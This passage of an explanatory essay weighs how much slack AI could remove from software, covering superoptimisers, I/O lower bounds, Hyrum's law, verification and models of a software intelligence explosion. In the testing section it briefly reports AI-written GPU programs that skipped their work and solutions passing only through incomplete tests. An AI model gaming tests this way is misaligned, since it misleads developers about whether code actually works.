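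IntentOS's language model is far too slow to answer every request, so the system stores the plans that programs need often. Writing the first plan for starting a program took about 56 seconds, while running a stored plan took 4.56 milliseconds. If a stored plan saved one millisecond per use, a program would have to use it more than 56,000 times to make up for the time spent writing it.

Most of the speed also comes from the smaller operations, which Wang and colleagues designed. They acknowledge that programmers could combine these operations by hand and that the language model mainly makes the process quicker and more flexible. IntentOS is better evidence that Linux's system calls contain some slack than that removing it requires an AI.

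In SchedCP, a 2025 research project, language-model agents study a particular workload and choose or write Linux scheduling rules for it. Linux can load these rules while it is running and return to its standard scheduler if they fail. Because the rules only have to suit one workload, they could make better decisions than the standard scheduler, which has to work acceptably for all workloads. Better decisions could save more time than the scheduler itself uses, because they also reduce the time programs spend waiting.

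### Should an AI write machine code directly?

Some people go further and argue that an AI should stop using human programming languages. Programmers need names, comments and a readable structure because they can't easily follow long lists of machine instructions, but an AI might not need this help. A compiler also has to be cautious. It usually can't tell whether two arrays overlap in memory, it must preserve the order of floating-point operations unless told otherwise, and by default it avoids instructions that older chips lack. An AI that knew the program's purpose and which chip it would run on could ignore these restrictions. Omohundro's "software synthesis" would have worked much like this.

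AI systems have already produced fast machine code this way. AlphaDev built its sorting routines one processor instruction at a time, and the engine that Gemini 4 Neon wrote in hexadecimal was reportedly 82% faster than llama.cpp.

The weakness of the argument is that readable source code costs nothing while a compiled program is running. Consider a C function that multiplies a price by a quantity:

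`int cost(int price, int quantity) { return price * quantity; }`

On an ordinary PC running Linux, an optimising compiler can turn a function that multiplies two integers into six bytes: 89 F8 0F AF C6 C3 in hexadecimal. They copy the first number, multiply it by the second and return the result. The bytes contain no names or comments, so longer names or a page of comments in the source code would not change them. An AI that wrote those bytes directly would produce the same program.

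The rest comes from the compiler's conservative assumptions, and programmers can remove many of these without leaving the language. In C they can tell the compiler that two arrays don't overlap, name the chip the program will run on, and allow arithmetic to be reordered. They can also request particular vector instructions through functions called intrinsics, as Leiserson did in his fastest matrix program, which was still in C.

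Schardl's code ran almost 16 times as fast as the compiler's best, which is good evidence that compilers can leave a lot of slack. But his gain came mainly from organising the calculation better, and an AI could do that in C as well. To find out whether writing in hexadecimal helped Gemini's engine, someone would have to ask the same model for the same engine in C and compile it with every optimisation available. Beating llama.cpp doesn't show whether hexadecimal helped, because llama.cpp is a different and much more general program.

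Interpreted languages make programs much slower, but switching to any compiled language removes most of the slowdown. An AI can write the program in C or Rust and let the compiler produce the machine code.

Writing machine code directly also has practical costs:

- Machine code works on only one family of processors. TechRadar notes that even llm.asm, which runs on ordinary PC processors, needs three sets of optional instructions that older chips lack. With source code, a developer can often compile the program again for a new chip.
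- Small changes spread through the program. Many jump instructions store the distance to their destination in bytes, so inserting one instruction can make several jumps land in the wrong place. Assemblers and compilers recalculate these distances automatically.
- A compiler catches many mistakes before the program runs, such as using a piece of text where a number belongs. In machine code both are just bytes, so an AI would need another way to verify its work.

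A superoptimiser, an older tool for finding better machine code, keeps the compiler and improves only short pieces of its output. It searches for the shortest or fastest sequence of instructions that does the same thing as a given one. The number of possible sequences grows very quickly with length. If there were 100 possible instructions at each step, for example, there would be 10^20 sequences of ten instructions. A learning system such as AlphaDev can search more selectively.

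A language designed for AI would be a compromise between C and machine code. It could require the programmer to state facts that help the compiler, such as the possible range of every number, which arrays never overlap and how often each part of the program will run. People leave these facts out because stating them is tedious, but an AI could supply them for every line. The compiler could then optimise more aggressively and check some of the claims.

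However, models learn languages from examples, and a new language has almost none. This probably contributed to the AI agents' poor results with FlyDSL in Yang and colleagues' tests, where a library of expert code later helped two of the models. So before a language for AI produced faster code than C, developers would probably have to write or generate many good programs in it. They would also have to build an optimising compiler.

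## What limits how much slack an AI could remove?

A result that Alan Turing proved in 1936 implies that no AI, however capable, can write a compiler that finds the fastest version of every program. Large gains are still possible on particular programs, so an AI rewriting the software stack would probably face more practical limits first. Many features that slow software down do something its users need, and the rewritten software must still give correct answers.

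### Why no perfect optimiser exists

Turing showed that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. To see how this relates to speed, suppose we use any program P to build a second program, Q. Q takes a number *n*, runs P for *n* steps, and returns 1 if P has stopped by then and 0 otherwise.

If P never stops, Q always returns 0, and the fastest equivalent of Q is a couple of instructions that return 0 without running P. If P eventually stops, Q returns 1 for large enough *n*, so that shortcut would be wrong. A perfect optimiser would therefore use the shortcut exactly when P never stops. Anyone with such an optimiser could tell whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

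The same argument shows that no procedure can always tell whether two programs do the same thing. Computer scientists jokingly call one consequence the "full employment theorem" for compiler writers: nobody can prove that a compiler is the best possible, so there may always be something left to improve. The theorem doesn't show how large the remaining improvements are, and they might affect only programs that nobody wants to run.

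In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some tasks have no fastest program. For every program that does such a task, another does it faster on all but a finite number of inputs, and the gap can be as large as one likes. For one such task, for every program that takes *t* steps, there is another that takes about log *t* steps on large enough inputs. Where the first program needs a million steps, the second needs about 20, and there is a third program that is faster than the second.

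This is less promising for an AI trying to speed itself up than it sounds, because Blum's theorem proves only that such tasks exist. It doesn't show that sorting or matrix multiplication is one of them, and many ordinary tasks may well have a fastest program. The theorem is also compatible with Hutter's result, which Omohundro cited, about an algorithm that comes within a factor of five of the fastest, because Hutter's comparison includes only programs that have a proof of correctness and a proved limit on their running time.

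Engineers can work around these theorems because they don't need a method that works on every program. Leiserson could see that swapping two loops didn't change his matrix product, and an optimiser can skip any change it can't verify is safe.

Short pieces of code without loops always stop, and their inputs have a fixed number of bits, so a computer could in principle compare two such pieces on every possible input. This quickly becomes impractical, because two 32-bit numbers have 2^64 possible combinations, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

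### Searching for the fastest instructions

Superoptimisers search for better versions of short pieces of code. In 1987 Massalin, in *Superoptimizer*, described a program that tried every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on, until it found one that did the same job as the original. One of its tasks was the function signum, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. A C compiler produced nine instructions for it. Massalin thought that most programmers would write eight, using comparisons and jumps, and that clever ones could manage with six. The superoptimiser found four:

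1. Add the number to itself. This moves its sign bit into the carry flag, a one-bit store that the processor uses for arithmetic.
2. Subtract a second register from itself, and subtract the carry flag as well. The second register now holds −1 if the number was negative and 0 otherwise.
3. Negate the first register, which sets the carry flag unless the number was zero.
4. Double the second register and add the carry flag.

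The last step gives 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1 for a negative number, 0 for zero, and 0 + 1 = 1 for a positive number.

The first version of Massalin's superoptimizer compared the complete logic of each candidate program with that of the original. It tested about 40 programs a second and could only handle programs of up to three instructions. The later version ran each candidate on a few inputs, starting with −1000, 0 and 456 for the signum function. Nearly all wrong programs failed immediately, so it could test 50,000 a second. Massalin then checked the programs that passed by hand.

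Even at that speed, the search becomes hopeless as programs get longer. The table assumes 15 possible instructions at each step (an invented figure) and no shortcuts:

| Length of program | Possible sequences | Time at 50,000 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 instructions | 51,000 | 1 second |
| 8 instructions | 2.6 billion | 14 hours |
| 12 instructions | 130 trillion | 82 years |
| 16 instructions | 6.6 million trillion | 4 million years |

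Massalin's search reached programs of 12 instructions in several hours, partly by skipping any sequence that contained a part with a shorter equivalent. Such shortcuts slow the growth in search time but don't stop it. On the table's assumptions, a computer a million times faster could search programs only about five instructions longer. An AI therefore can't optimise an operating system this way, no matter how much hardware it has.

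*Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) introduced STOKE, which makes random changes to a program, such as replacing an instruction or swapping two of them, instead of trying every sequence of instructions. It scores each version on its estimated running time and on how many bits of its output are wrong in a set of tests. STOKE keeps changes that improve the score and sometimes keeps one that makes it worse, because the route to a better program may pass through worse ones.

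One of STOKE's best results was for a multiplication routine used in encryption. The compiler GCC, with its optimisations turned on, split the calculation into four smaller multiplications. STOKE's version used a single multiplication instruction. It was 16 lines shorter than GCC's and 1.6 times as fast, and slightly faster than code that experts had written by hand.

STOKE works only on code without loops, so it could not have reordered the loops in Leiserson's matrix program or split the work among cores. It also does poorly when a wrong program's output is almost right. Schkufza and colleagues give the example of rounding a number up to the next power of two. In binary a power of two has a single 1, so a program that always returns zero gets all but one bit right. That program scores very well, and the search has no obvious way to improve on it.

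Language models can propose better changes than a random search. *SuperCoder* (2025) tested 23 models on speeding up assembly programs, using a collection of 8,072 programs. Most of the models achieved little. A model that the researchers trained for the task produced code that was on average 1.46 times as fast as the optimised output of GCC, a mature compiler, and 95.0% of its programs passed their tests. A developer could use the compiler's version whenever the new code fails a test, but wrong code that passes is a more serious danger.

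### Proving that little slack remains

If a superoptimiser has tried every shorter program, its result must be the shortest. For larger programs, someone has to prove a limit mathematically. *I/O Complexity* (Hong and Kung, 1981) proves a lower limit on how much data a program must move between a small, fast memory, such as a cache, and a large, slow one.

Hong and Kung treated a calculation as a game with pebbles on a diagram in which every point stands for a number. A red pebble means the number is in fast memory, and a blue pebble means it is in slow memory. The player has only *S* red pebbles, because fast memory holds only *S* numbers. The player can compute a new number only when everything it depends on has a red pebble, and tries to finish with as few transfers between fast and slow memory as possible. Hong and Kung proved that multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and columns by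 the ordinary method takes at least some fixed multiple of *n*³ ÷ √*S* transfers.

Smith, Lowery and colleagues (2017) found in *A Tight I/O Lower Bound for Matrix Multiplication* that the exact multiple is 2. Their proof can be pictured geometrically, with the calculation's *n*³ multiplications as small cubes filling a large cube. The numbers that a group of multiplications needs correspond to the group's shadows on three walls of the large cube. A cubic block with sides of length *a* contains *a*³ multiplications and casts three shadows of *a*² numbers each. No other shape contains more multiplications for the same total shadow area.

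Now divide the program into stretches that each read 2*S* numbers. With the *S* numbers already in fast memory, a stretch has at most 3*S* numbers to work with, or *S* for each shadow. It can therefore do at most *S*^1.5 multiplications, so the program needs about *n*³ ÷ *S*^1.5 stretches:

transfers ≥ about 2*S* × *n*³ ÷ *S*^1.5 = 2*n*³ ÷ √*S*

For Leiserson's matrices, which have 4,096 rows and columns, and a fast memory that holds 66,049 numbers (about half a megabyte), the bound is about 535 million transfers. A program that reads two numbers from slow memory for every multiplication would need 137 billion. A program that keeps a 256-by-256 block of results in fast memory and brings in 256 numbers from each matrix at a time would need about 554 million. That is within 4% of the bound, so even a superintelligent AI could barely reduce data movement further with the ordinary method.

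Matrix multiplication had more slack left on supercomputers. In *Red-Blue Pebbling Revisited*, Kwasniewski, Kabić and colleagues (2019) first found an order for the calculation on one processor that came within 0.03% of the lower bound on data movement, for a 10-megabyte fast memory. They then divided the work among many processors. Their program was on average 2.2 times as fast as established ones, which exchanged too much data for some matrix shapes or numbers of processors. This speed-up came nearly forty years after Hong and Kung's proof, in one of the most studied calculations in computing.

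However, a program can miss a bound without running much slower. Smith and colleagues found that a leading method moves much more data than necessary between main memory and the largest cache. This made little difference to its speed, because main memory could deliver the data fast enough.

These bounds also apply only to the ordinary method, not to Strassen's, which does fewer multiplications. Proofs of this kind work best for regular calculations, and nobody has a comparable bound for a web browser or an operating system. An AI rewriting those programs would have to keep looking for improvements without knowing how much slack was left.

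### What the apparent waste buys

Much of the overhead in ordinary software pays for something:

- Isolation lets several cloud customers share a machine without reading each other's data.
- Security checks stop small mistakes from becoming serious. In 2014 researchers found that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, trusted a length that a stranger had sent instead of comparing it with the real one. Attackers could use this flaw, known as Heartbleed, to read passwords and keys from a server's memory. One comparison would have prevented it.
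- Portability saves developers from writing a separate program for every device. Drivers give many different network cards the same interface, which llm.asm could leave out because it has no network support.
- Debugging information helps engineers find out why a program fails or runs slowly. The Linux distributions Fedora and Ubuntu now compile most of their software to use a processor register for keeping track of which function called which. Programs run slightly slower, but engineers can find much larger delays.
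- Compatibility keeps old programs and devices working. A new operating system can leave out decades of special cases, but then some of its users' software won't run.

An AI company that runs only its own trusted code could remove some security checks to save computing time. But its clusters also hold its models' weights, which are valuable to thieves, so removing the checks could cost the company more than the saved computing time is worth.

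A database illustrates the difference between removing slack and removing a feature. Suppose a shop's database uses 0.02 milliseconds of processor time per order, and the disk takes 1 millisecond to store the order permanently (invented figures). If the database handles one order at a time and waits for the disk before confirming it, each order takes 1.02 milliseconds and the shop can accept about 980 a second.

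Databases such as PostgreSQL let the operator switch off this wait, so that the database confirms each order immediately and writes it to disk later. Processor time is then the only limit, and the shop can accept 50,000 orders a second, 51 times as many as before. But the service now offers a weaker guarantee. If the database writes to disk every half second and the power fails, the shop could lose 25,000 orders that it has already confirmed.

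Part of the wait is slack, though. If 100 orders arrive together, the database can process them all in 2 milliseconds, store them with a single disk write and then confirm them. This takes 3 milliseconds in total, a rate of about 33,000 orders a second, and loses no confirmed orders. Databases already combine writes this way. An AI that measured only speed would prefer the first change, because an ordinary speed test doesn't include a power failure.

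### Behaviour that nobody promised

Programs can also depend on behavior in other software that its developers never intended. Programmers call this Hyrum's law, after Hyrum Wright, a software engineer at Google, who observed that once software has enough users, somebody will depend on each thing it visibly does, regardless of what its developers promised in the documentation.

In 2010 a speed improvement to Linux's standard C library broke the sound in Adobe's Flash Player. The library's memcpy function copies data from one place in memory to another. Its documentation said not to use it when the two places overlap, but Flash did so anyway. This happened to work while memcpy copied from the beginning, but a faster version for some processors copied from the end.

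For example, suppose that memory contains the letters xABCD and a program wants to move ABCD one place to the left. Copying from the beginning gives ABCDD, with the four letters in the right place. Copying from the end writes D over C before C has been moved, and the same happens to the other letters, so the result is DDDDD. The new memcpy behaved as documented, but people's videos now crackled.

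An AI that rewrites a widely used library would face many such cases. It could preserve everything the old version does, including accidental behavior, but would have to give up some of the speed-up. Or it could preserve only the documented behavior and repair the programs that break, if it can find them and has their source code. Sometimes the speed-up itself can break a program. Some early computer games used the processor's speed to time their action, so they became unplayable on faster machines.

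According to Lemire's *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*, Hanson, who took part in the 2008 debate, claims that software becomes less flexible and more fragile the more people change it, until they have to replace it. If this also applies to minds made of software, an AI that keeps modifying itself would eventually grow rigid.

Lemire disputes Hanson's claim that software declines as programmers change it. Linux began as a system for one kind of PC, and programmers have changed it constantly since. When Lemire wrote, it had over 20 million lines of code and ran on phones as well as much of the Internet. He attributes this to modularity. When the sound on a phone fails, the fault is probably in a sound driver of a few thousand lines, so nobody has to understand the millions of other lines. He also objects that Hanson gives no mechanism for the decline. If updates damaged software,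 heavily developed programs should decline fastest, and Lemire believes the opposite happens.

Lemire's examples are programs that survived, and people have abandoned many others. He accepts that hurried changes can make software hard to modify, and that mistakes in one layer can cause unexpected results in the layers above. Linux also became slower at many basic operations while it gained features. But Torvalds and Claude Code could still speed up small file reads in a system more than thirty years old, which is hard to reconcile with a strong form of Hanson's view.

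AI may have a similar problem with large programs. Angel (2026) argues in *superhuman AI coding still makes software worse* that both people and AI systems find a program harder to change as it grows, because they have to keep more of it in mind. He also suspects that models lose coherence when they work on code that other models wrote, but he gives no measurements to support this.

When programming takes little work, rigidity is less of an obstacle, because developers can replace a program that has become too hard to change. The new program still has to do what users relied on in the old one, and some of that may be recorded only in the old code.

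### Testing and proof

Developers usually check a rewritten program by running tests, which can miss many errors. *Challenges of AI-based software development* (Jackson and Meng, 2026) cites a York University study of AI-written solutions to real programming problems, in which 31% of the solutions counted as successful had passed only because the tests were incomplete. The study's result for GPT-4 is out of date, but using a better model doesn't make the old tests more complete. An AI searching for faster code will also tend to find gaps in the tests, as happened with the GPU programs that skipped their work.

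Some mistakes appear only when two cores act with exactly the wrong timing, and a test may run a million times without producing that timing. Hildenbrand and Dickins found the faults in the 2025 page-cache patch by reasoning about the code.

Formal proof covers every case. A person or program writes a precise specification, then a mathematical proof that the code always follows it, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. The best-known example in operating systems is the seL4 kernel, whose developers proved that its C code meets its specification. They kept seL4 very small to make this possible, but the proof is still much longer than the code and took specialists years to write, so proving all of Linux the same way would be an enormous job.

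Proofs about short pieces of code can take little computation. STOKE converts the old and new instructions into formulas and uses an automatic prover to check whether any input makes their results differ. Any such input becomes a new test, so later programs with the same kind of mistake fail quickly. The prover made fewer than 100 comparisons a second, while the tests ran at nearly 500,000 a second, so STOKE uses the prover only on programs that pass every test. To keep the proofs manageable, it also treats 64-bit multiplication as an unknown operation that always gives the same result for the same inputs.

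This approach suits an AI that rewrites existing software, because the old program serves as the specification and nobody has to write one. The proof only has to show that the new program behaves the same way. The new program would therefore also keep the old one's bugs, along with the accidental behaviour that Hyrum's law describes.

Language models could make larger proofs practical. A model can try thousands of wrong proofs without harm, since the checker rejects them. The checker also rejects programs that return zeros or recognise the test data, if the specification rules them out. But it would accept the database that confirms orders too early if nobody had specified that orders must survive a power failure.

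Proofs also depend on assumptions about the hardware. A proof that an operating-system kernel's code was correct would not have prevented Meltdown, because the flaw was in the processor.

### Should important software be slow to write?

One objection to rewriting the software stack quickly is that people should deliberately develop critical software slowly. *Slow Software*, an essay from SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems researchers, makes this argument. The researcher who wrote it spent the last decade making systems faster, in projects including Demikernel.

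Until recently, the most important software usually took the longest to write. Operating systems had to wait for new hardware, updates were hard to distribute, and programmers worked with basic tools such as C. These difficulties gave programmers time to think. Cloud companies can now update their software every week, and AI can write systems code as quickly as any other code. A programmer can therefore change software that thousands of services depend on without understanding how it works.

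The essay gives the example of a storage system that doesn't guarantee that every reader immediately sees the latest data. Its exact guarantees may be complicated and poorly documented. An AI could make a program faster by changing code that relied on one of these guarantees, and the programmer could easily miss the mistake. When the program fails, it may cause many others to fail too.

SIGOPS therefore proposes that effort increase with the number of programs that depend on the software and the damage a failure would cause. Programming tools could even add artificial barriers for important code. According to the essay, AI is acceptable for prototypes, test scripts or trying out different caching methods, where a mistake does little harm.

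AI can reduce the work of checking code as well as writing it. The programmer Ronacher describes human review as the bottleneck once machines write most of the code. One solution is to accept fewer changes, as the project Pi does by automatically closing contributions from people its maintainers don't yet trust. The other is to have machines review code as they write it, so that people see only code that has already passed strict checks. If tests and proofs also took little effort, a developer could check a new file system more thoroughly in a week than people used to in a year.

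Slow development isn't always careful either. The mistaken time-accounting setting in Linux stayed in place for months. Extra time helps only if somebody uses it to look for such mistakes. A second AI could do this, but it may misunderstand the storage system in the same way as the first, so machine review is weakest on the kind of mistake that concerns SIGOPS.

Some checks take time no matter who does them. Companies often release a new version on a few machines first, in case it fails in a way that testing missed. Suppose a bug crashes a machine once in every million hours of use, on average (an invented figure). A trial on 100 machines would take more than a year to reveal it, while a fleet of 100,000 would hit it about every ten hours. An AI could shorten the trial only by using more machines, reproducing the rare conditions in a test, or proving that the bug isn't there.

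## Would the gains feed on themselves?

Faster software could also speed up the work of improving it. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's chips can run 1,000 copies of an AI that codes as well as a good programmer. If the copies make the software that runs them twice as fast, the same chips can run 2,000 copies, which should find the next improvements sooner. But each improvement is usually harder to find than the last, so progress accelerates only if the extra copies more than make up for the extra difficulty, and it stops when nothing is left to improve.

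### Faster code alone soon runs out

A program that runs at a share *u* of its bound can become at most 1/*u* times faster without changing its calculation. For a training run that uses 40% of its chips' peak rate, a level many developers struggle to exceed, the limit is 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 times faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about GPU kernels, which can at most double in speed if they run at 50% efficiency.

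Suppose the 1,000 copies start with a slack of 2.5, and each round of work speeds them up by a factor equal to the square root of the remaining slack. The company can run about 1,580 copies after one round, 1,990 after two and 2,230 after three. The rounds may get shorter as the number of copies grows, and a more capable AI would reach the limit sooner, but the number can never exceed 2,500.

Small gains fade much earlier. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If Google spent the saved time on more research of the same kind, and 1% more research produced 1% more savings, the next round would save about 0.01% and all the later rounds together would add almost nothing.

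Cunningham and colleagues also describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of the work, but progress then stalls because the parts it can't improve come to take up nearly all the time, as in Amdahl's law.

One advantage of faster code over a better learning method is that it helps the AI that is already running. An AI that invents a better way to learn usually has to train a new model before it benefits. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell uses this training time to estimate how short each round of self-improvement could be. The gains from faster code could therefore arrive quickly, though they also run out quickly.

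New chips also bring new slack, as happened when vLLM moved to the B200. An AI could remove that slack each time, but it would then have to wait for a chip maker to release the next generation. The gains would be a series of one-time improvements that software alone would not sustain.

### How much have better methods gained?

Better methods can yield much larger gains. In the 2010 US report, algorithms contributed a factor of 43,000 to the speed-up on the production-planning benchmark, equivalent to roughly doubling the speed every year for 15 years.

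But this was a single problem, chosen as an illustration. Robert Bixby, who develops planning software, compared old and new methods on a large collection of such problems and found that the typical gain from algorithms was a factor of a few thousand over a similar period. Algorithms for other kinds of problem have improved much less.

Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson studied this more systematically in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), comparing the number of steps needed by published algorithms for more than 100 kinds of problem. About half of the problems had seen little or no improvement. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) summarises a similar analysis for very large datasets. Close to half of the classes of algorithm had gained almost nothing, around a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter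 had doubled in less than a year.

In sorting, the gain from a better method grows with the amount of data. A simple method takes about *n*² steps to sort *n* items, while a good one takes about *n* × log₂ *n*. The good method needs about 15 times fewer steps for 100 items and about 50,000 times fewer for a million. Mathematicians have proved that no method based on comparing pairs of items can do much better, so large further gains from such methods are impossible.

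Other researchers have run new software on old computers. Hippke's forum essay *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) estimates that the modern chess program Stockfish would play as well on a 1994 desktop processor as the supercomputer Deep Blue did when it beat the world champion in 1997. Hippke estimates that the improvement in chess software is equivalent to having about 100 times as much computing power.

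In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider tested programs for SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. They ran 20-year-old programs on new computers and new programs on 20-year-old computers, and found that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace found that algorithms had typically contributed between half as much as hardware and about the same amount.

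Chess and SAT programs have also become better tuned, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of new methods. But they show that a computer can stay underused for decades because nobody has thought of a better program for it.

### How fast are AI's own methods improving?

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress in AI by how much less computation it takes to train a model to the same standard. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computation needed for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, falls by two-thirds every year. Whitfill and colleagues (2025) tried to cover all stages of training, as did Ho in a 2026 article for the research organisation Epoch AI. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found different rates for small and large models.

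The table uses the rates that Cunningham and colleagues collected. The last column shows how long a 2.5-fold gain would take at each rate. That is the most that faster code could speed up a training run at 40% of peak.

| Estimate | Improvement per year | Time to gain a factor of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models (pretraining) | 1.5 times | 27 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models (pretraining) | 2.5 times | 12 months |
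| Ho and colleagues, 2024 (pretraining) | 3 times | 10 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues (all stages) | 3.5 times | 9 months |
| Ho, 2026 (all stages) | 10 times | 5 months |

Better methods are estimated to cut the number of arithmetic operations needed by a factor of 3 to 6 each year. At that rate, they deliver as much in 6 to 10 months as perfect code ever could, and they may do so again the following year. The two kinds of gain also combine, because the estimates for better methods leave out any improvement in how fast chips perform each operation.

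The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training, and partly because companies no longer publish how much computation their models use. A deeper problem is that Gundlach and colleagues could explain only part of the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that Ho's method attributed to algorithms between 2012 and 2023. When they removed important innovations from small models one at a time, they could explain a factor of less than 10. Adding other innovations from published research brought the total to less than 100.

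Most of the missing gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation, so the switch made little difference to small models and an enormous difference to large ones.

This matters for any loop that runs on a fixed number of chips. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example:

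capability = min(algorithm quality, training compute) × training compute

If a company has 100 units of compute, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it further, to 1,000, adds nothing until the company gets more chips. If real algorithms behave at all like this, AI researchers could invent better methods for years without being able to use them.

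A more optimistic explanation is that researchers have looked for methods that suit ever larger computers because they expected to have them. If the number of chips stopped growing, researchers might find more methods that help on computers of a fixed size. The historical data can't settle this, because computing power grew throughout the period.

### Forethought's model

The most detailed argument that software progress could sustain itself is Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Its scenario starts when AI can fully automate AI research, with 30 AI systems replacing each human researcher and each system thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The number of chips then stays fixed, and only the software improves.

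"Software" here means everything except additional computing power, including training data, learning algorithms and the programs around a model. Forethought counts software as having doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI.

The outcome depends mainly on *r*, the number of times software doubles in quality each time the total research effort so far doubles. If *r* is 1.2, doubling the total effort makes the software 2.3 times as good, which is enough to run 2.3 times as many AI researchers, so progress speeds up. If *r* is 0.8, the software becomes only 1.7 times as good and progress slows down. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate.

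Forethought begins with image-recognition programs, for which Epoch AI's data imply an *r* of about 1.4, and adjusts it in several steps:

- Better training also makes an AI smarter, which raises the estimate to 2.8.
- Improvements after the main training, such as fine-tuning and better prompts, raise it to about 4.
- Computing power for experiments stops growing, which lowers it to 3.
- Researchers can no longer look for methods that work only on larger computers, which lowers it to 1.7.
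- Easy improvements will have been used up by the time AI automates research, which lowers it to 1.2.

The final range for *r* is 0.4 to 3.6, so progress in this model could either speed up or slow down. The doubling in the first adjustment is a compromise between estimates of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Without the doubling, the remaining steps would give an *r* of about 0.6, and progress would slow down from the start.

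The speed of the loop follows from a simple rule:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(*p* × (1/*r* − 1))

Here *p* measures how much extra researchers help when they work at the same time, with a median estimate of 0.3. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months and that full automation cuts this to about 11 days, an eightfold speed-up. With an *r* of 1.2, each later doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. So in the median case, most of the acceleration at first comes from replacing human researchers, and comparatively little comes from the loop.

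The model also assumes that *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. From a starting value of 1.2, *r* drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to those limits. Across the whole range of assumptions, Forethought estimates a roughly 60% chance that at least three years' worth of AI progress would happen within a year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years' worth would.

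### How much of the distance is low-level code?

Forethought estimates the distance to the limits at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or 20 to 53 doublings. Removing slack of a factor of 2.5 would provide only 1.3 doublings, so the argument depends almost entirely on other kinds of improvement.

The estimate compares an AI's training with human learning. Forethought assumes that a person's brain does the equivalent of 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning, and that training the first AI able to automate research would take about 10^28. That leaves a gap of four orders of magnitude, which becomes two to six once uncertainty is included. It then lists ways in which learning could become more efficient than a human's:

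| Source of improvement over human learning | Assumed gain |
|---|---|
| More training data for the size of the brain | 10–100,000 times |
| Only data relevant to the job | 3–10 times |
| Better-quality data | 3–300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3–10 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 3–30 times |
| Better coordination between AIs | 3–10 times |

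Multiplying these gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought lowers the upper end to 10 because some gains may overlap, then adds the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude for catching up with human learning.

None of the gains in the table comes from a faster operating system, compiler or GPU kernel. The largest, for example, comes from applying to the brain a rule for training language models. The rule recommends about 20 tokens of training text for each adjustable number in the model. A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections, but Forethought counts only about a billion pieces of data in 30 years, one per second. Forethought acknowledges that the best ratio of data to connections could be completely different for a brain.

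An appendix gives an estimate of 1 to 2 for *r*, counting only improvements that let the same AI run with fewer computing resources. Even there, the examples are mostly changes to the model, such as training a smaller model to copy a larger one, removing unneeded weights, or storing the weights with fewer digits. Better caching is the example closest to ordinary software engineering.

In this model, faster code would act as extra computing power, both for running AI researchers and for testing their ideas. Under Forethought's median assumptions, code that ran 2.5 times faster would give software research a useful but one-time speed-up of about 1.7 times (2.5 to the power of 0.6, because extra effort partly duplicates existing work).

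Forethought describes its numbers as partly guesswork and its estimates of the limits as the most uncertain. The best-documented historical gain it cites is a hundredfold improvement in training efficiency over three years, far less than a millionfold.

Another important assumption is that more thinking can partly replace more experiments. If every new idea needs a large training run to test it, a million AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would spend most of their time waiting for results. Erdil and Barnett, whom Forethought cites as sceptics, doubt that such a feedback loop would continue beyond a tenfold gain.

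### Do programmers already reach the limits?

Cannell argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that there is not enough slack for a sudden software explosion. His main example is video games. Every few years new hardware allowed new methods, and programmers such as John Carmack quickly found most of what the hardware could do. After that, they could improve one thing only by giving up another. He says that no engineer, however clever, is likely to get a modern game engine running on an old Atari console.

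This agrees well with the evidence on heavily used routines. Intel's library had already solved Leiserson's matrix problem, and the best attention code for the B200 is within a factor of about 1.4 of the chip's peak. But "quickly" can mean years, as when FlashAttention-3 arrived two years after the H100.

The chess experiment is harder to reconcile with Cannell's view. A 1994 desktop computer could apparently have played at world-champion level, but nobody at the time knew how to write the program. The Atari example doesn't rule this out, because running one particular modern engine is a much harder test than finding a better program for some task. Cannell's argument is weaker when a different calculation might do the job than when programmers already know which calculation they want.

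He argues that a much better method for intelligence itself is unlikely. Many brain designs arose over hundreds of millions of years of evolution, but similar ones kept recurring, and AI researchers have since arrived at neural networks too. A method many orders of magnitude better would have to be very hard to find and also suit chips that companies increasingly design for today's methods.

Cannell and Forethought have similar estimates of the computation needed to match a lifetime of human learning. Cannell estimates 10^24 to 10^26 operations on graphics processors, and Forethought uses 10^24. They disagree about how much more efficient than the brain a learning system could be. Cannell thinks the brain is already close to the best practical trade-off, while Forethought assumes efficiency could improve by at least four more orders of magnitude. Nobody has built a system that learns much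 more efficiently than a person across a wide range of tasks, so there is no direct evidence for gains that large.

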